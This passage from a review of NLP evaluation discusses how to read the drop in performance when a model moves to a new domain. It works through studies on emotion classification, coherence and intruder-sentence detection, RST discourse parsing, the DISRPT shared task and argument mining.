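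For individual moves, difficulty mattered much more. Among fine-tuned NLI models, the in-domain difference accounted for 83% of the variation in the source drop and 6% of the variation in the target drop. For question answering, the figures were 75% and 14%. The definitions alone don't explain this gap, because the in-domain difference shares one term with each drop (SS with the source drop, TT with the target drop). The percentages differ because cross-domain scores followed the target's in-domain score much more closely than the source's (in NLI, the rank correlations were 0.82 and −0.28, respectively). Calderon and colleagues conclude that a large source drop often reflects a move to a harder domain, and that if only one drop is available, it should be the target drop. They add that these figures concern only variation. If the target drop were large but nearly constant, the in-domain difference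 would still account for most of the variation in the source drop.

### Prompted models

For a few-shot model, the source domain is just the domain of the examples in its prompt. Calderon and colleagues tested such models with four examples, taken either from the target domain or from another one. On aspect-based sentiment, GPT-4 scored 51.0 with examples from the same domain and 47.9 with examples from a different one. On the same test texts, the best fine-tuned model fell from 74.4 to 47.2, so it was far better in-domain but very slightly worse across domains. GPT-4's score also dropped less on sentiment analysis (95.2 to 94.7, against 95.5 to 91.7 for the fine-tuned model), but on NLI the fine-tuned model scored higher in both settings.

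GPT-4's largest source drop on aspect-based sentiment was 28.9 points, but its largest target drop was only 6.9. It did badly on some domains regardless of which domain its few-shot examples came from. All four sign combinations were common among few-shot models, but for fine-tuned models the classic combination made up more than half the cases in most tasks.

These small target drops are not good evidence that few-shot models learn the property better from their examples. If four examples hardly influence a model, its score mostly reflects what it learned in pretraining. However, *Enhancing Cross-task Transfer of Large Language Models via Activation Steering* (2025) reports that examples from another domain can help when the two domains are close and can lower the score when they are far apart, as school science and medical questions are.

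### Measurements from 2026

The most careful recent matrix comes from Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*. They used ten social-media datasets in five languages, labelled for joy, sadness, anger or fear, and fine-tuned two multilingual models that other researchers had already adapted to emotion recognition. The first model's average macro F1 fell from 0.717 in-domain to 0.553 when it had trained on a different dataset, a drop of about 16 points. The second model's average fell from 0.690 to 0.596 on the eight datasets it had not seen before the study. The drops varied widely between datasets. For a new dataset, Piccolo and colleagues estimate a drop of 7 to 27 points for the first model and almost nothing to 19 points for the second.

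The best training source for a dataset was often the same collection in another language, which suggests that how people collected and labelled the texts mattered more than the language. Ren and colleagues broke down the drop in offensive language detection, and their results suggest the same.

Without further fine-tuning, the second model scored 0.616, so fine-tuning it on one emotion dataset lowered its score on the others by about two points. The model had evidently learned something specific to that dataset, which could equally be the annotators' idea of anger or an accident of how the data was collected. Comparing in-domain and cross-domain scores would not have revealed the drop, because that comparison leaves out the model's score before fine-tuning.

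OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, prompted without labelled examples, averaged 0.706, about one point below the first model's in-domain score and 15 points above that model's cross-domain score. GPT-6 Luna has no source domain among the ten datasets, so it has no source drop. A local model's score is not a ceiling, since GPT-6 Luna scored 0.854 on a German dataset with 1,388 training texts, where the local model scored 0.712. On GoEmotions, an English dataset with 24,802 training texts, the local model scored higher, at 0.778 to GPT-6 Luna's 0.563.

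AI-text detection offers a simpler case, in which a large source drop has two substantial parts. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports a classifier whose F1 fell from 96.94 on its own benchmark to 67.23 on another. Classifiers trained on that second benchmark score only about 80 on it. Of the 30 points lost, about 17 are in-domain difference (96.94 − 80) and about 13 are target drop (80 − 67.23).

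### What a fair comparison controls

**Training size.** A model trained on 25,000 texts may beat one trained on 1,400 whatever the domain. Calderon and colleagues gave every domain within a task the same number of training examples, and *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025), which fine-tuned one small language model on a series of datasets, drew 10,000 examples from each. Often the target domain has too few examples to match the source training set, as was the case for every dataset in *WILDS*. *WILDS* instead replaces some of the source training examples with target examples, keeps the total the same, and tests on the target. This can understate the in-domain score, since the model has to fit both domains. But if the model does well on both, the result also shows that λ, the lowest combined error in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, is small.

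Leave-one-domain-out designs pool domains for training, which adds data as well as variety, so either could explain a gain. *REVELIO* (2025), a study of estimating people's task load during activities such as driving and gaming, separates the two by keeping the pooled training set no larger than a single source. Training on several domains was significantly better than training on the best single domain in only one of eight comparisons, and significantly worse when the target was driving.

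Calderon and colleagues balanced the labels in their classification tasks and fixed the share of unanswerable questions in question answering at 20% in every domain. When they let that share vary between 5% and 40%, RoBERTa-large's average drop hardly changed (0.29 to 0.47 points), but its largest source drop rose from 6.0 to 13.7 and its largest target drop from 2.5 to 10.6. Someone who looked at a single pair of domains could easily have mistaken the effect of different label proportions for a failure to generalise.

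A fine-tuned model's score depends partly on random choices made in training, such as the order of the texts. A number called the seed determines these choices. In the emotion study, the best and worst of three seeds differed by about two points on average, so a drop of one or two points in a single run means little. A prompted model's score varies with the wording of the prompt instead. Across four versions of the question, the standard deviation was 1.3 points for GPT-6 Luna and 7.3 for Qwen3.5-2B, a much smaller model.

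The majority-class baseline must be calculated on the target dataset, since it can change completely between domains. In the English part of MLMA, a program that always answers "offensive" is right about 88% of the time. A human baseline helps show how far any labeller's score would drop. Yang and colleagues gave annotators instructions and a few examples from the source dataset, then asked them to label 1,000 texts from each target. The annotators averaged 80.1%, while the best model averaged 74.6%, down from 89.2% on the original GLUE tasks. The model lost 14.6 points but was only 5.5 points behind the annotators, so part of its loss probably reflects hard texts or labels that the source examples did not prepare anyone for.

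### Choosing a model without target data

Before testing, researchers choose settings such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) and when to stop training. They usually try several settings and keep the model that scores best on a validation set, which is labelled text kept out of training. If that text comes from the target, the target is no longer unseen. The researchers may then pick the model that happened to rely least on a shortcut, which they could not have done without target labels.

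Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much the way of choosing settings matters. They compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, choosing the settings in three ways. The first used validation data from the training domains. The second held out each training domain in turn and kept the settings with the best average on the held-out domains. The third used validation data from the target domain, which they do not consider a valid way to compare methods. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

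The effect was largest on Colored MNIST, the digits whose colour is a misleading cue. The table gives average accuracy on the unseen domain for ordinary training and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every training domain:

| Source of the validation data | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
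| Each training domain held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Target domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM appeared to beat ordinary training by nearly 12 points when the researchers used target data to choose the settings, but by about two points at most when they did not. The score for ordinary training varied by 24 points depending only on how they chose the settings. The choice mattered less when averaged over all seven datasets, where ordinary training scored 67.0%, 63.8% and 68.9% under the three procedures, and no method beat it by more than one point under any of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method for generalising to new domains is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings.

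Settings for language models should also be chosen without using target data. Calderon and colleagues chose theirs on source validation data only. They found that a model's worst cross-domain score could fluctuate considerably from one pass through the training data to the next, so stopping training when the target score was highest would have inflated the result. With a prompted model, trying several prompts and reporting the one that scores best on the target inflates the result in the same way. Piccolo and colleagues avoided this by averaging over their four prompt versions.

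As a compromise, *WILDS* chooses settings on a third group of domains, separate from the training and test domains. This requires more labelled data. It also slightly understates the drop from in-domain to cross-domain scores, because *WILDS* uses the same settings for both, and settings chosen for in-domain testing would have raised the in-domain scores a little.

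## Do language models learn document coherence and discourse structure?

A text is coherent if each sentence follows from what came before and leads into what comes next. To get examples for training, researchers usually label a published text coherent and a damaged copy of it incoherent, which is cheaper than asking people to rate texts. A model trained on such pairs may learn to recognise the damage rather than incoherence in general.

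### Finding the intruder sentence

In *Evaluating Document Coherence Modelling*, Shen, Mistica and colleagues (2021) tested whether models could detect a sentence swapped in from a similar document. They used the opening sections of about 106,000 Wikipedia articles and the first few sentences of about 73,000 CNN news stories, and put an intruder sentence into slightly under half of them. A model had to decide whether each sentence after the first was the intruder. In one example, a sentence in a short biography of an Irish handball player is replaced with one about a twelve-time Asian champion. The new sentence begins with "it", which refers to nothing in the text.

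A random intruder sentence would have been easy to spot by its topic, so for each text the researchers retrieved the ten most similar documents from the same source and drew one sentence from each. They discarded candidates that were too similar to the sentence they would replace, because only someone who knew the relevant fact could catch a near copy with that fact changed. They then ran XLNet-Large, a language model they had fine-tuned for the task, on the remaining candidates and, where possible, kept one that was difficult for the model.

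They also checked whether intruder sentences could be identified on their own. XLNet-Large, trained to judge each sentence without the rest of the text, scored 55.4% on Wikipedia, where always answering "no intruder" scores 55.1%. On CNN it scored 50.8%, against 51.0% for always answering "no intruder". This is a partial-input baseline, like the hypothesis-only classifiers for NLI, but here it detected almost no clues within the sentences. It would miss clues in how a sentence relates to the rest of the text, such as a name that appears nowhere else.

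The best model was ALBERT-xxLarge, whose pretraining included judging whether two passages were in the right order. These are its accuracies at saying whether a text contained an intruder:

| Move | In-domain, source | In-domain, target | Cross-domain | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN to Wikipedia | 96.9 | 81.7 | 66.6 | 30.3 | 15.1 |
| Wikipedia to CNN | 81.7 | 96.9 | 89.1 | −7.4 | 7.8 |

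About half of the 30-point source drop into Wikipedia arises because Wikipedia is harder even for a model trained on it. Shen and colleagues suggest that CNN stories are easier because they contain many named entities and because the intruders came from a smaller pool of documents. In Calderon and colleagues' terms, the move into Wikipedia is "classic" and the move into CNN is "unobserved". The target drops in the two directions differ only by a factor of two, although the source drops make the directions look like opposites.

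Shen and colleagues concluded that the models had a limited capacity to learn a general representation of coherence, though they accepted that differences in style between the two sources played a part. The target drops support a milder conclusion. A model that had seen only encyclopedia articles distinguished damaged news stories from intact ones with 89.1% accuracy, against a majority-class baseline of 50.6%, so much of what it learned carried over. But the researchers damaged both sets of texts by the same procedure, and an artefact of that procedure would carry over too, just as crowd workers' writing habits carried over between the genres of MultiNLI.

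### How can a model beat people at this?

Five crowd workers judged each Wikipedia test text and were told not to look anything up. Their accuracy was 66.6%, the same as that of ALBERT-xxLarge trained on CNN, while the version trained on Wikipedia reached 81.7%. The gap between people and the Wikipedia-trained model was wider for locating the intruder, with F1 scores of 35.9 and 71.5. The CNN-trained model scored 33.2. One of the researchers also labelled 100 CNN texts and got 74.0% right, against the model's 96.9%.

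The model probably does so much better than readers because the label is only loosely tied to coherence, not because the model is better at noticing that a text doesn't hang together. The label records that somebody swapped a sentence, and some swaps leave a readable text. Shen and colleagues examined 100 Wikipedia texts with a swapped sentence and found a break in the flow of information in 58, a logical contradiction in 26 and a factual error in 35, with some texts in more than one group. In 27 of them, the factual error was the only fault. In one text about the Newport Tower, the new sentence puts the building on a beachfront avenue. Nothing in the passage rules this out, so a reader would have to know where the tower is to notice the error.

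ALBERT may have learned relevant facts during pretraining, because its data included Wikipedia. The researchers drew the test texts from old versions of Wikipedia and kept only those that differed enough from the current article, but this mainly protects against someone looking up the answers. Among the texts on which all five workers agreed, the model got 181 damaged texts right that the workers got wrong, and 97% of these required fact-checking. The model also failed to recognise 73 undamaged texts as coherent when the workers did. The researchers took this as evidence that the better models were checking facts while judging coherence.

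A comparison with a weaker model supports the same conclusion. BERT-Large scored 67.0% when trained and tested on Wikipedia, and 64.0% when trained on CNN and tested on Wikipedia. Moving from BERT-Large to ALBERT-xxLarge therefore added 14.7 points in-domain but only 2.6 points across domains, so most of the stronger model's gain on Wikipedia depended on training on Wikipedia. The scores fit two explanations and can't distinguish between them. The stronger model may be using remembered facts, which fine-tuning on Wikipedia would encourage. Or incoherence may be subtler in Wikipedia, and CNN may have too few subtle examples for a model to learn from.

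If the first explanation is right, part of the 15.1-point target drop occurs because the model trained on CNN loses a shortcut. That part would count against the view that the Wikipedia-trained model learned coherence, even though the drop appears in the CNN-trained model's score.

Pretraining alone was not enough for either domain. When the researchers froze ALBERT's weights and trained only a small classifier on top, the model scored 57.3% on Wikipedia, the same as the majority-class baseline for the texts on which most workers had agreed.

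### A source that cannot teach coherence

Shen and colleagues also tested ALBERT-xxLarge on an older dataset by Chen, Chu and Gimpel (2019), which has damaged texts from Wikipedia and from a chat channel about the Ubuntu operating system. When trained and tested on the Wikipedia part, the model scored 96.8%, close to the human score of 98.0%. This is far above 81.7%, probably because nobody had filtered out the easy intruders. When trained on the Ubuntu chats and tested on Wikipedia, the model scored 53.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

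The target drop of 43.7 points is the largest in the study, but it is very weak evidence about whether ALBERT can learn coherence. The model also scored close to chance on the Ubuntu chats themselves, so it had learned nothing there that could transfer. One of the researchers tried the Ubuntu task by hand and found that it depended much more on expert knowledge of software packages than on coherence. The order of the messages may make sense only to someone who knows the packages, in which case the labels would be effectively random for a model without that knowledge.

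The Wikipedia-trained model also scored near chance on the Ubuntu chats, probably for the same reason. If a careful reader struggles to tell coherent from incoherent text in a test set, a low score on it cannot show that a model has failed to learn the difference. The source drop would also be misleading here, because from Ubuntu to Wikipedia it is close to zero, as it would be for a model that had transferred perfectly.

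### Hand-made probes

To find out what kinds of incoherence the models could detect, Shen and colleagues edited the intruders in damaged Wikipedia texts, making about 100 examples of each of eight changes. They flipped the gender of a pronoun, for instance, so that a sentence in a man's biography said "she". Most edited sentences are fine by themselves and clash only with the surrounding text. If a model is sensitive to the clash, the intruder should become easier to find. These are the F1 scores before and after each edit:

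| Edit to the intruder | ALBERT-xxLarge trained on Wikipedia | ALBERT-xxLarge trained on CNN | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| "she" to "he", or the reverse | 74.0 → 99.4 | 21.6 → 94.4 | 35.8 → 89.2 |
| "she" or "he" to "it" | 71.8 → 80.3 | 20.2 → 72.0 | 36.6 → 81.9 |
| "it" to "she" or "he" | 81.0 → 83.9 | 27.6 → 61.0 | 29.8 → 83.7 |
| Past tense to future | 79.8 → 84.1 | 38.0 → 68.4 | 40.9 → 75.3 |
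| Sentence negated | 79.5 → 82.4 | 28.1 → 47.3 | 40.4 → 77.2 |
| Implausible number | 63.9 → 74.3 | 23.0 → 39.0 | 37.3 → 61.5 |
| "but" to "and", or similar | 83.5 → 81.9 | 41.6 → 42.9 | 40.5 → 49.2 |
| "this" to "these", or similar | 75.2 → 76.5 | 30.9 → 30.9 | 38.0 → 39.0 |

The model trained on CNN missed most of the original Wikipedia intruders, but it found nearly all of them once the pronoun had the wrong gender. The pretrained models XLNet-Large and RoBERTa-Large did even better after the same training, with F1 scores of about 97 and 98. None of these models had been trained on examples of flipped pronouns, so they must have tracked who the text was about. This is a real part of coherence, and they did it in a domain they had not been trained on.

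A model can have a low cross-domain score because it learned nothing general, or because it learned a few general things that the target dataset seldom tests. The probe results support the second explanation for reference to people and, less strongly, for tense. They don't support it for connectives such as "but" and "therefore", where the CNN-trained model gained 1.3 points and even people gained only 8.7. The CNN-trained models gained more than the Wikipedia-trained ones, but this is less impressive than it looks because a model that starts at 21.6 has far more room to improve than one that starts at 74.0.

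There are two other reasons for caution. The edited sentence was already an intruder, so the edit adds to any existing signs that it didn't belong. Shen and colleagues also report these scores only for damaged texts, so it is unclear how often the same models would flag a pronoun that is unusual but correct.

### Changing the damage as well as the domain

An artefact of the swapping procedure might help a model in both of Shen and colleagues' domains, so a better test would change the procedure too. *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling* (Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin, 2021) trained models on Wall Street Journal articles and copies with the sentences shuffled, then tested them on other kinds of incoherence. In each test, the model had to score the more coherent of two texts higher, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

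| Model | Shuffled articles (source) | CNN intruders | Wikipedia intruders | Wrong story endings | Summaries rated by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Coherence Discriminator | 90.4 | 61.2 | 55.1 | 51.8 | 54.2 |
| Unified Coherence model | 94.1 | 67.2 | 56.0 | 49.4 | 46.3 |
| XLNet, one shuffled copy at a time | 98.2 | 92.0 | 70.9 | 71.8 | 64.8 |
| XLNet, improved training | 98.6 | 93.4 | 72.0 | 74.6 | 67.2 |

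The two older systems had become good at detecting shuffling, with more than 90% accuracy on shuffled articles, but were close to guessing on nearly every other test. XLNet, trained on the same articles, did much better on every other test in the table, though it led by only a few points on shuffled articles. The fine-tuning data and any artefacts in it were the same, so the difference must come from the models, presumably in large part from XLNet's more extensive pretraining. Fine-tuning still mattered, since XLNet's scores fell to 71.7% on shuffled articles and 60.0% on CNN intruders when its own weights were frozen.

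The improved version compared each article with five shuffled copies at once and selected copies that were hard for the model to distinguish from the original. These changes raised scores by less than half a point on shuffled articles and by one to three points on the other tests. An in-domain score near its maximum can hide such differences.

The expert ratings are the most useful test here because nobody deliberately damaged those texts. Three experts rated summaries written by 16 automatic systems, and the model had to prefer the summary with the higher average rating. Its score of 67.2% is well below 98.6%, but many of the pairs must have been close in quality, and the study includes no model trained on the ratings. We therefore can't tell how much of the 31-point source drop comes from a failure to transfer and how much from the difficulty of the comparison.

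### Parsing the structure of a text

Linguists can also describe the structure of coherence in detail. In Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which William Mann and Sandra Thompson introduced in 1988, an annotator draws a tree over the whole text. For example, the annotator would first cut the sentence "The library closed early to save money, although students complained" into elementary discourse units, which are roughly clauses: "The library closed early", "to save money" and "although students complained". The first two units join into a larger span, in which the first is the nucleus, or central part, and the second is a satellite with the relation "purpose". The third unit then attaches to that whole span as a satellite with the relation "concession". The annotator keeps joining spans in this way until a single tree covers the document.

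A parser is a program that builds such trees. Researchers score it with F1 at increasing levels of strictness. The span score measures only whether the parser grouped the right units, and the nuclearity score also measures whether it identified the central part. Another score covers the relation labels.

Liu and Zeldes (2023), in *Why Can't Discourse Parsing Generalize?*, trained and tested parsers on the two largest English RST corpora. RST-DT has 385 Wall Street Journal articles from 1989. GUM, in the version they used, has 193 documents in 12 genres, including interviews, fiction, travel guides and conversations. The two corpora follow the same guidelines for cutting texts into units, but their relation labels differ somewhat, so Liu and Zeldes left relations out of the comparison between corpora. For the better of their two parsers, averaged over five runs, the scores were:

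| Move | Score | In-domain, source | In-domain, target | Cross-domain | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RST-DT to GUM | Span | 76.5 | 69.9 | 65.3 | 11.2 | 4.6 |
| RST-DT to GUM | Nuclearity | 65.9 | 57.0 | 49.5 | 16.4 | 7.5 |
| GUM to RST-DT | Span | 69.9 | 76.5 | 72.7 | −2.8 | 3.8 |
| GUM to RST-DT | Nuclearity | 57.0 | 65.9 | 57.4 | −0.4 | 8.5 |

Liu and Zeldes emphasise that the parser trained on newspaper articles got much worse on GUM, while the one trained on many genres got slightly better on RST-DT. They take this as evidence that the mix of genres in the training data is crucial. But those are source drops, and RST-DT is the easier corpus, as they acknowledge. The first parser's target drops are about the same in both directions, and their other parser's were smaller when it was trained on newspaper articles (2.4 and 4.1 points into GUM, 5.4 and 9.3 into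 RST-DT). The target drops therefore show no advantage for the more varied corpus, although both parsers clearly learned something specific to their training corpus.

Their better evidence for variety comes from a separate experiment with a fixed amount of data. They trained parsers on about 5,700 units from either three genres or six, and tested them on genres that none of the training sets contained. The average relation score over the test genres was 40.0 with six training genres, compared with 38.0 and 38.4 with two different sets of three. The gain was about one point across all three scores. The effect is real but small, and these parsers trained on only about a quarter of GUM.

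Transfer also varied across parts of the parsing task. Splitting texts into units transferred fairly well. A segmenter trained on RST-DT scored 89.9 on GUM, three points below one trained on GUM, presumably because finding clause boundaries depends mostly on grammar. Identifying the document's central unit transferred very badly. The parser trained on RST-DT found it in 4% of GUM documents (a single document), against 38% for the parser trained on GUM. News stories tend to put the main point near the top, so a parser trained on newspapers could learn to look there, a shortcut that would work less well in other genres. Liu and Zeldes did not test this explanation.

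### Genre or annotation?

Two corpora differ in their annotators' habits as well as their texts. To isolate the effect of genre, Liu and Zeldes used a single corpus, GUM, with the same guidelines throughout. They removed one genre at a time from the training data and compared the results on that genre with those of a parser whose training data included it. Both parsers were tested on the same documents, so the drop in score is a target drop, apart from the small effect of having less training data.

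Over the eight larger genres, the nuclearity score fell by about 2.9 points on average, much less than the 7.5-point target drop from RST-DT to GUM. The change varied widely by genre. On how-to guides, the nuclearity score fell by 9.3 points and the relation score by nearly 10. On biographies, the relation score fell by 8 points. On news, all three scores rose slightly when the parser was trained without GUM's news texts, probably because the remaining genres contained similar material.

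In the how-to guides, for example, the parser correctly linked the advice not to use a joke with the clause "until you're completely comfortable with it", but gave the relation the wrong label. "Until" and "once" often state a condition in instructions, whereas in news they nearly always introduce a time. In the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), another set of annotations on Wall Street Journal articles, 94% of the explicit relations marked by "once" are temporal. Like "not" in the NLI datasets, "until" is a legitimate cue rather than an artefact of the collection. Its weight depends on the genre, and a parser that has seen no instructions cannot learn the weight it has there.

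Accuracy on genres held out of training suggests that parsers depend heavily on such cues. It was 86% for purpose, which "in order to" often marks, and 79% for conditions and similar relations, which usually come with "if". It was 36% for evaluation and 31% for restatement, which have no regular marker and require the reader to compare longer stretches of text. Simply adding GUM's training data to RST-DT's did not improve scores on RST-DT. Liu and Zeldes suspect that most of the score comes from obvious cases that are similar in every corpus, and that a parser learns these from either corpus alone.

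Parsers have improved since. *Worth Their Weights?* (Gessler and Zeldes, 2026) reports a fine-tuned parser with a span score of 79.5 and a nuclearity score of 69.1 on RST-DT when the units are given. Both are above the human scores Liu and Zeldes quote for that corpus, 78.7 and 66.8. As with the intruder sentences, doing better than people on a test set is not quite the same as understanding texts better, because a parser trained on hundreds of documents from one project may match that project's conventions more closely than a second annotator does. Gessler and Zeldes trained and tested within each corpus, so their scores do not show how much of the improvement would carry over to another corpus. They also did not check for contamination, and the annotated trees of both corpora are available online.

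### Labelling relations across many corpora

Since 2019, a recurring competition called DISRPT has brought together discourse corpora from different projects. In one of its tasks, a system must identify the relation between two pieces of text that are known to be related. Until recently each corpus had its own labels, which made transfer hard to measure. For 2025, the organisers mapped them all onto 17 shared labels, such as cause, contrast and elaboration. Each team had to submit a single model for 38 corpora in 16 languages, as described in *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection* (Braud, Zeldes and colleagues, 2025). The organisers also had to redraw PDTB's split between training and test articles, because PDTB overlaps with RST-DT and test articles from one corpus would otherwise have been training articles in the other.

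Six of the corpora supplied no training data. The table sets the winning system's accuracy on each of them beside its accuracy on a corpus with training data in the same language and annotation framework:

| Corpus without training data | Accuracy | Comparable corpus with training data | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENTLE, RST-style labels | 68.3 | GUM, RST-style labels | 76.5 | 8.2 |
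| GENTLE, PDTB-style labels | 67.3 | GUM, PDTB-style labels | 73.5 | 6.2 |
| TED talks, English | 69.0 | PDTB | 83.5 | 14.6 |
| TED talks, Portuguese | 70.3 | CRPC | 78.6 | 8.3 |
| TED talks, Turkish | 58.7 | TDB | 68.7 | 10.0 |
| CovDTB | 71.5 | SciDTB | 84.3 | 12.8 |

Like source drops, these differences may partly reflect how hard the new corpora are. No one can compute a target drop for these corpora without training data from them, and GENTLE is a challenge set of unusual genres, such as poetry and legal texts, that would probably be hard even for a model trained on similar texts. Still, a system with fewer than four billion weights kept most of its accuracy on corpora it had never trained on, although in most cases it had trained on others annotated in a very similar way.

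CovDTB is the partial exception. *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which describes the winning system, reports that no training corpus was of the same kind. The system received extra information with each pair of texts, including its position in the document and whether the speaker was the same. Removing this information made little difference for most corpora, but raised accuracy on CovDTB by nearly five points. The system may have learned how position relates to the label in its training corpora, and that relation may be different in CovDTB. However, the evidence is thin, because chance differences between runs can account for three points: when the organisers reran the system, its accuracy on CovDTB was 71.5% instead of the reported 68.2%.

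### Prompted models and annotation conventions

Large language models that have not been fine-tuned for discourse have so far done badly at these tasks, though they might seem less likely to pick up a corpus's artefacts. One of the competing teams reports in *CLaC at DISRPT 2025* (2025) that its prompting methods did not perform well, and the organisers confirm that they fell short of fine-tuning. In Gessler and Zeldes' experiments, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, had to build trees from raw text after seeing a few annotated examples. On the strictest score it reached 28.2 on RST-DT and 19.4 on GUM, while a fine-tuned parser based on a model with 150 million weights reached 48.6 and 40.3. Formatting errors explain part of DeepSeek's low score on RST-DT, since its output for 9 of the 38 documents was malformed and counted as entirely wrong.

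Another part may be that choosing the right label takes more than understanding the text. Sediqin and Argamon (2026) point out in *RAG-RST* that annotators might label the same two clauses "elaboration" or "background", and that the boundary between such categories depends on a convention. They gave LLaMA-3 pairs of spans from RST-DT. With no examples, its F1 was 0.794 for nuclearity and 0.738 for relations. When they showed it the 50 most similar labelled pairs from GUM, the scores rose to 0.846 and 0.788, without changing the model's weights.

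If a prompted model lacks only a convention, its low score understates what it knows about discourse, and a fine-tuned model's high score overstates it. The five-point rise fits this account, and examples from one corpus helped with another. But a model can also learn from labelled examples which labels are common, and the researchers chose the number of examples using the same data on which they reported these scores, which would inflate the gain a little. LLaMA-3's F1 of 0.738 without any examples is harder to explain away. The model evidently already had a good deal of relevant knowledge, unless its pretraining data included the annotations.

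Evidence from inside the models also supports the view that some of this knowledge is general. In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on 23 language models. They used the 2023 DISRPT corpora with an earlier set of 17 shared labels. For the best model, a probe trained on all languages together matched or beat probes trained on single languages in most cases. By contrast, a smaller fine-tuned system scored 17.8 points higher when the researchers trained a separate copy for each corpus than when they trained one copy on all of them. A separate copy can learn one project's conventions and artefacts without having to reconcile them with those of other projects. The joint copy may also have been too small for so many languages.

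*Discursive Circuits* (2025) looks for the internal connections that a model relies on to handle a discourse relation. When the researchers included about 200 connections, those identified on PDTB worked almost as well on corpora from another genre and from two other annotation frameworks as connections identified on those corpora. With fewer, the PDTB connections did worse, which the study attributes to features specific to each dataset.

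## Do language models learn what an argument is?

Argument mining is the automatic detection of arguments in text, usually by finding claims, which are statements that need support, and premises, which are the reasons given for them. People can often recognise an argument on a subject they know little about, because an argument depends on how its parts relate and not on what they are about. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, illustrate this with the pattern "X should Y, because Z", which fits both a sentence telling students to study because it improves their grades and one about using less plastic because of ocean pollution.

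Feger and colleagues tested four models on 17 datasets and concluded that the models learn "datasets, not arguments". Earlier studies had given reasons to suspect this, but had also shown that the people who build these datasets don't agree on what an argument is.

### Six datasets of claims

In *What is the Essence of a Claim?*, Daxenberger, Eger and colleagues (2017) compared six English datasets in which annotators had marked claims. They read 50 claims from each and found that the annotators had marked very different things. In the "microtexts", short texts that each contain a single argument, about half the claims included "should", as in "The death penalty should be abandoned everywhere." In a dataset of blog comments, the claims included the single word "Bastard." and a casserole recipe.

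They then trained classifiers on each dataset and tested them on all six. A logistic regression model, which adds up weighted features such as words and grammar, averaged a macro F1 of 65.1 in-domain and 56.2 across domains. A neural network fell from 66.4 to 55.0. Random labels scored about 50, so little of either model's ability carried over. Some of the failures were probably due to too few training examples rather than artefacts. When the network trained on a web dataset with only 211 claims, it found no claims at all in the student essays.

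Daxenberger and colleagues also checked whether models transfer better between datasets with similar vocabularies. They measured similarity by comparing the 500 most frequent words in each dataset, and controlled for the number of claims in the source and the proportion of claims in the target. Similarity had no significant effect on transfer for any of their 15 systems. This was surprising because similarity predicts transfer very well in part-of-speech tagging, where a program labels words as nouns, verbs and so on.

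A few words mattered much more, above all "should". A rule that calls every sentence with "should" a claim scored 76.1 on the microtexts, better than the logistic regression model trained on them (74.4) and not far below the best system (79.8). Daxenberger and colleagues conclude that the essence of a claim in these datasets is little more than a few lexical clues. "Should" is only partly an artefact, since people use it to recommend things in any kind of text. But it is much more common in the microtexts' claims than in those of the other datasets, and a question such as "Should governments spend more money?" contains it without claiming anything.

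### New topics under one definition

A low cross-domain score is hard to interpret if claims are defined differently in each domain. Stab, Miller and Gurevych (2018), in *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by applying one definition to eight controversial topics, including cloning, gun control and school uniforms. Their dataset, usually called UKP, contains about 25,000 sentences from web pages, which crowd workers labelled. To count as an argument, a sentence had to give evidence or reasoning for or against the topic. "We should abolish all Federal wage standards" would be a typical claim in the microtexts, but it is not an argument in UKP because it takes a side without giving a reason.

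Stab and colleagues trained models on seven topics and tested them on the eighth, then compared them with models trained on the eighth topic. Averaged over four neural models, the F-score was about 0.11 lower for the models trained on seven topics (0.62 versus 0.73), even though they had far more training data.

Most of the loss came from missed arguments. On a new topic, recall fell from about 0.80 to 0.44 while precision rose from 0.68 to 0.74, so the models found fewer arguments but were right more often when they flagged one. Of the 100 missed arguments the researchers examined, 61 did not mention the topic explicitly. For example, a model failed to connect cloning with shorter waiting lists for organ donation. A model trained on no debates about cloning may not have learned this connection, so this kind of error can occur without a dataset artefact.

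A later model nearly closed the gap. Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and Søgaard (2021), in *Spurious Correlations in Cross-Topic Argument Mining*, fine-tuned BERT on UKP with three labels: argument for, argument against and no argument. Its macro F1 was 0.642 on unseen topics and 0.665 when its training data also included the test topic. Taken alone, these scores suggest that the model had learned to recognise arguments on any topic.

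The researchers then looked at which words influenced its decisions, using LIME, a tool that deletes words from a sentence in many combinations and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output. Across the eight topics, 62.5% of the 20 most influential words were topic words, such as "uniforms" or "reactors". For gun control, none of the 20 was a general argument word such as "if" or "because". Frequent words, which topic words often are, tend to get higher totals in LIME, but the argument words were still missing after correcting for frequency.

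Topic words can help on an unseen topic if it resembles the others. Debates about gun control and about the death penalty both mention crime, for instance. To test this explanation, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues trained a restricted model that could see only closed-class words (everything except nouns, verbs and adjectives) and 67 other words that occurred in all eight topics. They tested both models on unseen UKP topics and on two other datasets:

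| Test data | Unrestricted model | Restricted model | Target included in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen UKP topics, three labels | 0.642 | 0.501 | 0.665 |
| Wikipedia sentences on 50 topics, two labels | 0.656 | 0.670 | 0.813 |
| Online debates about vaccination, two labels | 0.504 | 0.569 | 0.856 |

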